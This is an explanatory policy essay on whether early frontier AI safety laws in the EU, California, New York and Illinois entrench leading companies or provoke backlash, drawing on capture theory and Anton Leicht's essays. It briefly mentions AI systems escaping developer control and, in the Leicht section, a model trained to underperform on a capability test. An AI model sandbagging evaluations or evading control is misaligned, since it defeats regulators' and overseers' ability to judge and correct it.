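# Can early mandatory AI safety rules entrench incumbents or provoke backlash against later reform?

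## What the dispute is about and which AI safety rules exist

Governments have begun to place legal duties on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The European Union adopted such duties in 2024 and California in 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which apply from January 2027. All of these laws deal with severe harms, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Some of the people who take those dangers most seriously fear that a binding rule adopted too soon could leave matters worse than having no rule.

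The worry about early AI safety rules has two parts, which people often conflate. One is that an early rule will protect the leading companies, because they can afford lawyers and testing staff that a newcomer perhaps cannot. The other is that an early rule will provoke opposition that then blocks the stronger rules the technology may later require.

The claims about entrenchment and backlash need different evidence. To judge whether a rule protects the leading companies from competition, one would look at costs, market shares and which new firms enter the business. The evidence on whether a rule makes later ones less likely to pass is political, namely votes, campaign money and repeals.

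Entrenchment and backlash can each occur without the other. If a state required an expensive licence for training any large model, and the leading companies welcomed it, newcomers would stay out, nobody powerful would complain, and the law might last for decades. If the duties instead fell only on the few richest developers, and they responded by spending heavily to unseat the legislators responsible, their small rivals would lose nothing, but the next safety bill would probably fail. Entrenchment can even make backlash less likely, because a company that profits from a rule has a reason to defend it. But the firms that the rule shuts out, and their investors, may organise against it, in which case the rule would cause both entrenchment and backlash.

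### The terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An influential early use of "frontier" in this sense is in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because they wanted duties to apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They also admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute.

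Legislators have therefore had to base their rules on something they can measure. A *threshold* is the level of computing power, spending or revenue above which a rule applies. The three American state laws, for example, cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A *mandatory frontier safety rule* is a legal duty on frontier developers, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting dangerous incidents, that is aimed at severe harms.

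An *incumbent* is a company already leading the market when a rule arrives, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was when California's law took effect in January 2026. *Entrenchment* is a lasting advantage that a rule gives incumbents over present or future competitors. It does not include a setback that a newcomer overcomes in a few months. If a compulsory audit cost every developer ten million dollars a year, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, while a start-up might never launch.

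*Regulatory capture* is the steering of a rule or regulator towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from those of the public. A clear example would be an industry persuading legislators to remove its legal liability in return for publishing a document. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) proposes a similar exchange. The bill, introduced in February 2026 and separate from the law that Illinois later passed, would free a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. These terms alone do not establish capture, which also depends on who pushed for them and whether the public lost by the exchange. Capture also does not always entrench incumbents, since an industry may use it only to weaken a rule, and a rule with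 no real force does not keep newcomers out.

*Backlash* is organised opposition, provoked by a rule or a serious attempt to pass one, that aims to reverse the rule or block later measures. The sponsors of New York's law described something similar in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, where they accused technology lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to defeat or weaken the bill. This is the winning side's account, and lobbying against a pending bill is ordinary politics. Supporters of regulation worry about opposition that continues after the vote.

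Backlash is one kind of *policy feedback*, the effect of a policy on later politics. Feedback is self-reinforcing if it builds support for the policy and self-undermining if it builds opposition. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a small provision that could build support by giving a standing body of officials a professional interest in the law's future. It creates a state office, charges large developers for its running costs, and requires the office to report every year from 2028 with any amendments it recommends.

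*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law. In 2025, Republican lawmakers tried to preempt state AI regulation by putting a ten-year moratorium on it into a federal budget bill (Tran, *Governing Frontier AI*, 2025), but the attempt failed. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

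### What "early" means

People who call a rule early may mean that it comes before the harm. The state laws are early in this sense. They define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and legislators did not wait for such an incident. Others mean that the technology is still changing, so nobody yet knows which of its features a rule should target. Still others mean that the rule lacks a stable political majority and one bad election could undo it. A rule can be early in one sense but not another. For example, a law passed the week after a disaster comes after the harm, but it may lose its majority as soon as news coverage fades.

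The difficulty underlying this dispute is called the *Collingridge dilemma*, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could easily change how it develops, but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

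AI legislation already offers an example of poor foresight. California's legislature passed a first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill used the 10^26 threshold, on the assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power used to train it. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power when a user asks a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Other leading developers soon copied o1's method.

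Ball and Ramakrishnan also expected the opposite error: as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations when Illinois passed its law in 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold chosen in 2024 failed to cover a powerful small model almost at once, and within a few years it may no longer single out the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the rules on the company, for instance on its yearly spending on AI research. The state laws partly do this with their revenue test, but a developer must still cross the computing threshold before any duties apply.

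Anderljung and colleagues based their case for acting early mainly on the other half of the dilemma, that control becomes hard later. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, and its developer may not notice. Safeguards on a model already in wide use are difficult to make robust. Models also spread, and regulators cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. On this view, regulators who wait for proof of harm may be too late to do anything useful. But Anderljung and colleagues warned against overregulation as well as delay.

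Collingridge advised preferring decisions that can be corrected later. When a rule is easy to fix, an early mistake does little harm and the case for acting soon is strong. Much of the dispute is therefore about how easily an early AI law could be corrected. If the fears about entrenchment and backlash are right, correction will be harder, because incumbents who profit from a flaw will defend it, and opponents angered by a clumsy law may prefer to repeal it rather than repair it.

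### The rules in December 2026

Four sets of frontier safety rules matter most here.

| Rule | Main duty | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models (2024) | Document the model; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Heavier duties generally start above 10^25 training operations | Duties apply since August 2025; European Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
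| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report critical incidents within 15 days | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (December 2025, amended March 2026) | Similar publication duties; report incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration opened November 10, 2026 |
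| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Similar publication duties; report incidents within 72 hours; undergo a yearly independent audit | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |

Only one chapter of the European AI Act, Articles 51 to 56 on general-purpose models, resembles the American frontier laws. Most of the act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists categories ranging from banned practices such as social scoring, through "high-risk" uses such as sifting job applications, to systems that pose little or no risk. The distinction between the general-purpose chapter and the rest matters for judging what became of the act, because European legislators have already revised parts of it.

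Colorado's 2024 AI law is missing from the table for a similar reason. It regulates uses of AI, addressing discrimination in decisions about things like jobs and loans, rather than catastrophic risk or the size of a training run. It still comes up constantly in this debate because Colorado passed a broad AI law before other states did, then delayed and rewrote it. That history is evidence of what can happen to an early AI law, but it is rather indirect evidence about frontier safety rules.

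The three state laws are similar. New York's March 2026 amendment brought its law closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, and Illinois borrowed from both. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together form a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

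This standard is fairly mild. None of the three laws specifies how safe a model has to be. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. In New York, breaking that framework counts as a violation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. No state official approves a model before release. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but the company can meet that condition by filing information about itself and paying its share of the costs. Anderljung and colleagues had discussed measures as strong as licences for frontier models. The states have mostly enacted the part of their programme that lets governments and the public see what developers are doing.

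Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they are complying with the law's framework and transparency duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

On paper, these laws put most of the burden on incumbents. A New York developer with a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to write a framework, and the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers. To help newcomers, California's law also includes a plan for a public computing cluster that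 start-ups and academic researchers could use. These provisions don't settle whether the laws entrench incumbents, because a small company, and especially its investors, may plan around the duties it would face above the revenue threshold.

### Four views and what divides them

There are roughly four views, and a person can hold more than one. The first is that early rules protect the largest AI companies. The second is that early rules provoke opposition to later ones. The third, more hopeful view is that early rules make later ones easier to pass, because regulators and information are already in place and companies are used to complying. The fourth is that a mild first law takes the place of a stronger one, because legislators feel they have dealt with the problem.

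Much of the dispute is about facts. For entrenchment, the main one is how much compliance costs a small developer relative to its other expenses. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and counted only five to ten American firms that do it. If safety paperwork costs very little compared with chips, it is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market, but rules that bring long delays or frighten off investors could. It also matters which companies lobbied for or against the rules, and what changes they obtained.

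Backlash is harder to establish because companies and investors who expect regulation may organise against it whether or not a first law has passed. To blame the law, one has to show that without it they would have spent less on fighting regulation or lost more often. The history of rules for older technologies can help, though the car and chemical industries differ from one whose leading product may be out of date within a year.

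The American record so far gives some support both to people who hope for stronger laws and to those who fear that weak ones will stick. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 included outside audits, and Illinois made them law less than two years later. In between, New York's legislators amended an act they had already passed, moving it closer to a milder law that California had enacted.

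## The view that early rules protect the largest AI companies

Because they distrust regulators, free-market writers fear that safety rules will mostly help the biggest AI companies. Critics of corporate power, who agree with them on little else, share this fear because they distrust the corporations.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in technology start-ups, gave the best-known version of this view in June 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked US senators for an agency to license powerful models. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) argued that AI chief executives would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by start-ups and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

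On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, another venture capitalist and President Trump's White House adviser on AI at the time, made the same charge. He accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called it "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman sided with the company (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

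Sacks's charge conflates two kinds of start-up. A few train their own frontier models, and a costly rule could help Anthropic by hurting them. Far more buy access to models from companies like Anthropic and build products on top. These start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so it has no obvious reason to want them harmed.

Some people who make this charge do not compete with the companies they accuse. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, is an investor in Anthropic and says he is proud of it, but in September 2026 he warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could produce an oligopoly (Open Magazine, *AI Safety or Market Control?*, 2026).

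That same month Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and proposing how to regulate the industry, and this time much of the criticism came from the left. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow, and objected to letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump foolish to deny that AI needed regulation, but opposed letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the leading companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law, which bars competitors from colluding, a ruse. The exemption would let the companies legally agree to slow down together, and the worry is that this may also make it easier for them to agree on other things.

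The two camps draw opposite conclusions from the entrenchment argument, and accepting it is compatible with favouring strict rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants private bodies to do most of the governing. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, want an openly anti-capitalist AI policy that confronts the companies' interests instead of accommodating them. Noah and Karpf want governments to regulate AI without letting the companies decide the rules.

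### How a cost can become an advantage

The simplest way rules can favor large companies is that many compliance costs stay about the same however much a company sells. Lawyers and engineers need roughly as long to write a safety framework for a model with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. If a rule cost every developer $5 million a year, a firm with $20 million in revenue would spend 25% of it on compliance, while a firm with $10 billion would spend 0.05%.

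Measuring the cost against revenue probably exaggerates the gap at the frontier. A young company that trains a frontier model mostly spends its investors' money, and $5 million is less than 2% of a $300 million budget. The comparison also no longer holds if the rule exempts small companies.

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money, provided that the rule costs its rivals more. This is the standard explanation for why a large company might want a fixed cost that it must also pay. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave it in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*.

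A large company generally gains from a rule that raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own cost per customer, as long as few customers leave. For example, a large developer and several small ones might sell much the same service for $10 a month. A new rule adds one cent per customer to the large company's monthly costs and a dollar to those of the small ones. If the small companies raise their price to $10.50 and absorb the other 50 cents, the large company can charge $10.50 too. After covering its extra cent, it makes 49 cents more a month on every customer it keeps.

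Rivals can face higher costs for reasons other than size. Anthropic, for example, could comply with a duty to monitor how people use its models because customers reach them through computers that it controls or has arrangements with, and it already does such monitoring. Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal for company-based rules, explains that developers of downloadable models often cannot monitor use, and that people who have a copy can remove its safeguards (Ball, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). For those developers, the duty could amount to a ban. Andreessen's fear for open-source competitors is most convincing for rules like this. The three American state laws mostly require developers to publish and report things, which open-source developers can do as well as anyone.

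A safety rule can raise prices only if it burdens the competitors who are holding them down, and at the frontier it may not. According to the R Street Institute, the technological lead has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. R Street cites these figures as a reason companies may seek protection from the state. But the same competition limits how much protection a safety rule could give. Google can pay for compliance as easily as OpenAI can. A costly rule might protect the leading group from outsiders, but it would not protect its members from one another, and much of the competition seems to come from within the group.

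Frontier AI might also become concentrated even without safety rules. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that because training a leading model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost, and the market tends towards one or a few producers. If three companies dominate frontier AI in 2030, that alone will not prove that California's law caused the concentration. Vipra and Korinek expected fierce competition among models somewhat behind the frontier, so a costly rule that also covered those models could do more harm to competition.

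### How an industry gets the rule it wants

The theory of regulatory capture explains how a large company might get the rules it favors. In the theory's classic source, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit.

The argument is that companies have more reason to lobby over a rule than consumers do, because each company has more at stake. Suppose a rule moves $1 billion a year from 300 million consumers to five companies. Each consumer loses about $3, which is too little to be worth writing to a legislator about. Each company gains $200 million and can justify spending much of it on lobbyists, so the legislator hears from the companies. The R Street Institute adds that some of the losers cannot complain, because they are entrepreneurs who have not yet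 founded the companies that the rule would keep out.

*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, cites a standard example of regulation protecting incumbents. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that decided which airlines could fly where in the United States, approved no new major carriers in 40 years. It could keep new airlines out because every airline needed its permission. A frontier AI law that requires developers to publish documents gives officials no comparable power, so the airline case is relevant mainly to proposals to license AI models.

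Capture can also happen without any pressure, because officials depend on the industry for facts. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes two gaps in what officials know. They may lack technical expertise, since agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists. Even with good engineers on staff, they will not know how companies adjust their systems in use, how customers behave, or what trade-offs companies make internally. So officials ask the companies, which tend to describe the problem in a way that favours rules they can easily meet.

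An industry expert who helps define "frontier developer" also helps decide which companies bear the cost of compliance. Adam Thierer, a researcher at the R Street Institute, has observed that AI incumbents often write the regulation that governs them, according to an article carried by the institute. This influence doesn't require corruption. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists gaps in expertise, staff who move between industry and government, and influence over the agenda as ordinary routes to capture.

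Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had paid for a ballot initiative to create strong privacy rights. Legislators rushed through their own law to head it off, relying partly on wording and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. By Dickinson's account, the industry worked to shape the bill rather than kill it, and won exceptions and favorable definitions. When a new state agency later wrote the detailed rules, large technology companies commented on drafts and hired former officials to run their compliance departments.

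The story is good evidence that companies influenced the law, but weaker evidence that the law entrenched them. In its own impact assessment, California forecast that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the costs, but the forecast doesn't show that they did. Some of the lobbying also made the law milder, which would have reduced the burden on small companies too.

A count of capture in AI policy has a similar limitation. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by researchers critical of the industry, found 249 instances that matched known patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Its definition of capture also covers lobbying for weak rules or none, so the count supports the claim that AI companies try to steer policy, but not that they steer it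 towards costly rules.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The idea that industries get the rules they want doesn't explain why many people with nothing to gain campaign for the same rules. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle offered an explanation he called "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, the law closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the closures on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because their legal competitors were shut. The Baptists supplied a public reason for the law, so politicians could please the bootleggers without mentioning them.

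In Andreessen's version for AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are the chief executives. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison the next month on a podcast sponsored by his own firm. But in the R Street Institute's account, nobody needs to be cynical, and an AI executive may share the campaigners' fears. The campaigners talk to legislators year after year and teach them to think of AI mainly as a source of danger, which creates an opening for companies that want to shape the resulting controls.

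Andreessen's main historical evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American banking reform that followed the financial crisis. He writes that Congress presented it as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", and that those banks are now much larger. But some of their growth since early 2008 came from emergency mergers two years before the act passed, such as JPMorgan Chase's purchase of Washington Mutual. To blame Dodd-Frank, one would need to know how large the banks would have become without it.

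Yandle's theory is also hard to test on any single company. Anthropic might support a safety bill because it sincerely fears catastrophe or because it wants to burden its rivals, and its support alone would not show which. The theory fits opponents of regulation just as well. Libertarians may object to an AI law on principle, while investors object because it would lower the value of the start-ups they own. Andreessen and Sacks both come from venture capital, but having an interest in the outcome does not make them or Anthropic wrong. A better test is what companies asked legislators to add or remove, since a company seeking an advantage should push for duties that its rivals would find hard to meet.

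### Why AI, and why early rules

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf has made the most direct case that AI safety is unusually open to regulatory capture (Metcalf, *AI safety and regulatory capture*, 2025). Metcalf accepts that researchers, politicians and the public widely support safety regulation, but considers that support part of the danger because powerful organisations can use popular rules to enrich themselves unjustly. He urges caution, describes the injustices that captured safety rules could cause, and criticises several proposals for preventing capture.

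Dickinson, citing Metcalf, lists three features that make AI vulnerable: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These features reinforce one another. When the technology changes every few months, officials' knowledge becomes outdated and they have to consult experts again. When only a handful of companies have trained a frontier model, there are few experts to consult, and most work for the companies the rule will govern. In an older industry, a regulator could turn to retired engineers, university departments or dozens of smaller firms.

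Timing matters to this view mainly because a legislature that acts while only a few companies have the expertise will probably base the standard on how those companies already work. Dickinson describes large technology firms presenting their internal practices as "best practices", aware that competitors with fewer resources or differently built systems will struggle to follow them. A newcomer with a cheaper or safer method might then have to spend money imitating a procedure designed for someone else's product.

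California's AI law partly fits the critics' description. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all done voluntarily before the law was passed. But each developer writes its own framework, so the law copies the form of the incumbents' practice and leaves most of the content open. A law that required particular tests, chosen from those the leading companies ran in 2025, would fit the description much better.

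A fixed threshold covers more models over time, so a rule can also begin to burden small companies years after it passes. Ball warns that some of them may be unable to comply. Companies that already have lawyers and lobbyists will be best placed to influence any correction to the rule. The R Street Institute notes that large incumbents have already organised themselves politically, while most small technology firms have not.

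Waiting does not reliably spread expertise, which weakens the argument from timing. If Vipra and Korinek are right about the economics, fewer companies may be at the frontier in five years than now, and regulators may depend on them more. Delay helps only if someone uses the time to build knowledge outside the companies, for instance by training public officials or paying for independent research.

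### Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball accepts that frontier AI needs some form of governance. He thinks frontier companies pose distinctive risks and that existing law is not enough. He objects to giving the job to a single government agency, but capture by AI companies is only a small part of his objection. He says technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. This is in tension with the charges made by Andreessen and Sacks, although those charges are aimed at newer companies than the ones Ball has in mind.

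Ball worries more about incumbents outside the AI industry. Advanced AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies, which are some of the strongest interest groups in American politics. If one agency had broad power over frontier models, all of these groups could pressure it for protection. His example, taken from a Nevada bill, is a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. A rule like that would protect incumbent law firms and hospitals and hurt AI companies.

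Ball considers such conflicts political and thinks elected legislatures should settle them openly. He argues that a technical agency lets politicians avoid the choice. He also asks why people who dislike monopolies elsewhere assume regulation must have only one supplier. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

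Ball's argument applies to the laws now in force only to the extent that they give officials discretion. New York's new office cannot hold back a model because lawyers object to the competition, though an agency that approved each release could. His argument is therefore a warning about what a regulator might do as its powers grow, and he concedes that interest groups will press for favours under any system, including his own.

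### Whether a rule can help incumbents and still be worth having

The main reply is that even if these arguments are largely right, a safety rule may still be worth having. Governments require companies to run long clinical trials before they sell a new drug. The trials are expensive, which favors large pharmaceutical firms, but few people think governments should abolish them. On this view, entrenchment is a drawback that legislators have to weigh against the harm a safety rule prevents.

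Vipra and Korinek take entrenchment seriously and still want regulation. They list regulatory capture among the dangers of a concentrated AI market, and they want competition authorities to watch for lobbying meant to keep newcomers out. They also recommend safety and quality standards for the most capable models, and think the producers of these models may need to be regulated like public utilities. When customers have few alternatives, a producer can neglect quality without losing them, so a concentrated market needs regulation more than a competitive one. They suggest that concentration may even make AI somewhat safer, because companies under less pressure from rivals can spend longer on safety before a release. They weigh this against higher prices and the risk that one flawed model does damage everywhere at once.

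Dickinson prefers to rely on general law, such as liability for negligence and fraud, but he acknowledges that the California privacy act "did meaningfully expand user rights" and led other places to consider similar laws. So by his account, a law that industry helped write still achieved some of what its supporters wanted.

Whether safety rules are worth the lost competition depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Among the critics, Andreessen calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error, so for him that danger gives no reason to accept a cartel. The R Street Institute says that safety legislation invites capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". That may well be true, but it cannot show that the legislation is a mistake, because whether capture is worth accepting depends on the size of the risk. Someone who sees a one in a hundred chance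 of a disaster that kills thousands, and thinks a rule would halve that chance, might accept a fair amount of lost competition in return.

The same reasoning is a problem for supporters of mild laws. A rule that does little for safety can justify only a little entrenchment. If a publication requirement changes nothing about how companies build their models, it does not justify even a small burden on newcomers.

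Supporters of a rule also have to show that no alternative would give the same protection with less harm to competition. R Street proposes private governance by insurers and voluntary standards bodies, and mentions credit-rating agencies as a model. They are a poor model because the three largest agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis, and took their fees from the issuers. Ball's certifiers would at least have a government overseer and compete on cost. But certification also has fixed costs, and a start-up that could not afford it would remain exposed to lawsuits from which its larger competitors were protected.

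## The view that early rules provoke opposition to later ones

An early AI safety law could make later ones harder to pass, even if it had no effect on competition. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, has developed this argument in a series of essays since late 2024. He believes the severe risks of AI are real.

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) reviewed two years of attempts by safety campaigners to turn the excitement over ChatGPT into binding rules, and was unimpressed by the results. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, President Biden's executive order on AI safety looked unlikely to survive, and the European Union's AI Act had used up a lot of political goodwill. Leicht doubted that these efforts had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. The campaigners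 had also acquired organised and well-funded opponents.

### How an early rule makes enemies

Campaigners have to describe the dangers vividly to win support for strict rules on systems that do not exist yet. Leicht says they usually hedge carefully, but the hedges are lost in short meetings and press coverage, and politicians remember a prediction of disaster. His example is the warning that AI could help people develop pathogens, which some officials thought was more urgent than it was. When later evidence suggested that the models of the time posed limited biological risk, the campaigners lost credibility. Officials who remember a false alarm may ignore a later warning that is better founded.

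But a danger can be real even if the predicted date was wrong. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) listed biological weapons among the three most notable AI threats that American officials should prepare for.

Early rules also require companies to file reports as soon as the law takes effect, while the benefit is a disaster that does not happen, perhaps years later. Nobody's life gets visibly better in the meantime, so few voters have a reason to defend the law. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) supports this point with a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. AI's risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, had the least in every demographic group. The test measured reactions to messages, though, and people might behave differently if someone tried to repeal a law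 they already had.

Campaigners also need allies, and the opponents of those allies may then oppose the safety rules too. In Europe, the safety campaigners mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. To save the act from failing at the last minute, they sided with a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let critics present the bill as an attempt to slow down AI and protect jobs. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (February 2025) argues that American safety policy was close enough to the Democrats to suffer when they lost, but that they didn't consider it important enough to make it law when they won.

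Finally, opponents of one bill learn how to fight the next. Critics of SB 1047 included both academics who favour open-source AI and companies smaller than the leading developers. According to Leicht, most of them still opposed the bill after its sponsors made substantial concessions. He expected them to return faster and more effectively, because they now knew each other and which arguments worked.

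This prediction has held up only moderately well. California enacted SB 53 less than a year after Leicht's essay, and New York and Illinois followed. Leicht acknowledged in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that the accelerationists, who want AI developed quickly with little regulation, had "ultimately shrugged and accepted" the California law. But SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, so either the opponents were weaker than Leicht expected or they were strong enough to make legislators ask for less.

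### Building institutions first

Leicht's alternative was to spend those two years building expert public bodies. His template was the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023, which study advanced models and advise their governments. Companies have little reason to resist an institute that has no power over them. It can hire specialists and earn a reputation, and politicians will take its recommendations seriously when a danger becomes concrete.

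Avoiding binding rules did not protect the whole American programme from a change of president. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that this discarded tools designed to detect the kinds of risk his administration later faced. The American institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2026, Leicht and Phillips-Robins called it the government's deepest repository of AI expertise, but said that neither the government nor outside evaluators could yet test models on a large scale before release.

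An institute that can only advise also has no power to act on what it finds. Leicht has since proposed starting with transparency, then adding outside audits, and then making narrow interventions where problems remain. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a critic's reply, asks what happens if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous. Unless a law lets officials act on the finding, they must rely on the company's cooperation or improvise with powers meant for something else.

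Leicht's argument depends on AI's dangers growing fairly smoothly, with medium-sized harms along the way that alert the public. He conceded that his view is less persuasive if dangerous abilities arrive in a sudden jump. He also said that campaigners who believed they had only one chance should have pushed harder than they did.

### How Leicht's view changed

In February 2025 Leicht was still urging restraint, telling campaigners to avoid "politically poisoned wins", such as broad state AI bills. He argued that if an unpopular clause in one of them drove a few start-ups out of business, opponents would blame the safety movement, while the law would barely affect what the leading developers did.

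By July, Leicht had added a technical reason for patience, arguing in *A Moving Target* that nobody knew enough about where AI was heading to write comprehensive rules. He still opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and he supported transparency rules because they would be useful whatever form the technology took. But he thought modest rules had a political problem too, because campaigners who call AI the riskiest technology ever and then ask for minimal provisions give politicians little to champion.

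Legislators could avoid the timing problem by passing a law now that takes effect only when AI reaches a specified level of ability. Leicht was sceptical, because companies cannot tell when a law with a vague condition will apply, and a developer could train its model to underperform on a precise test. Legislators also get little credit for a law that has no effect for years.

In October 2025 Leicht changed his mind about waiting and urged safety campaigners to seek a narrow but serious federal law as soon as possible, accepting the preemption of some state laws in return. He suggested including at least light testing before release or some regulation of developers as companies. A year earlier he had thought time would help by making the dangers more tangible. Now he expected public attention to go to jobs and child safety, and he thought campaigners on those issues would have little reason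 to fight for clauses about frontier risks. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) predicted a short opening for federal legislation after the November 2026 elections, but warned that legislators in a hurry might produce a bad law.

He also became less confident that smaller harms would come first. In an August 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he said he saw few scenarios in which gradually worsening incidents would build awareness of catastrophic risk. By the standard he set in 2024, this weakens his case against acting early. But he still does not advocate sweeping early rules. He told ChinaTalk that useful safety measures were already available and needed only the attention of senior officials, which they were beginning to get.

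By then Leicht also had an example of the harm that delay can do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that it alarmed companies that tested it. In June the Trump administration, which had been hostile to AI regulation, abruptly banned access to Mythos worldwide, then lifted the ban at the end of the month. Leicht called this a logical result of having built no capacity beforehand. He said that officials who ignore a problem for long enough will overreact the first time they have to confront it.

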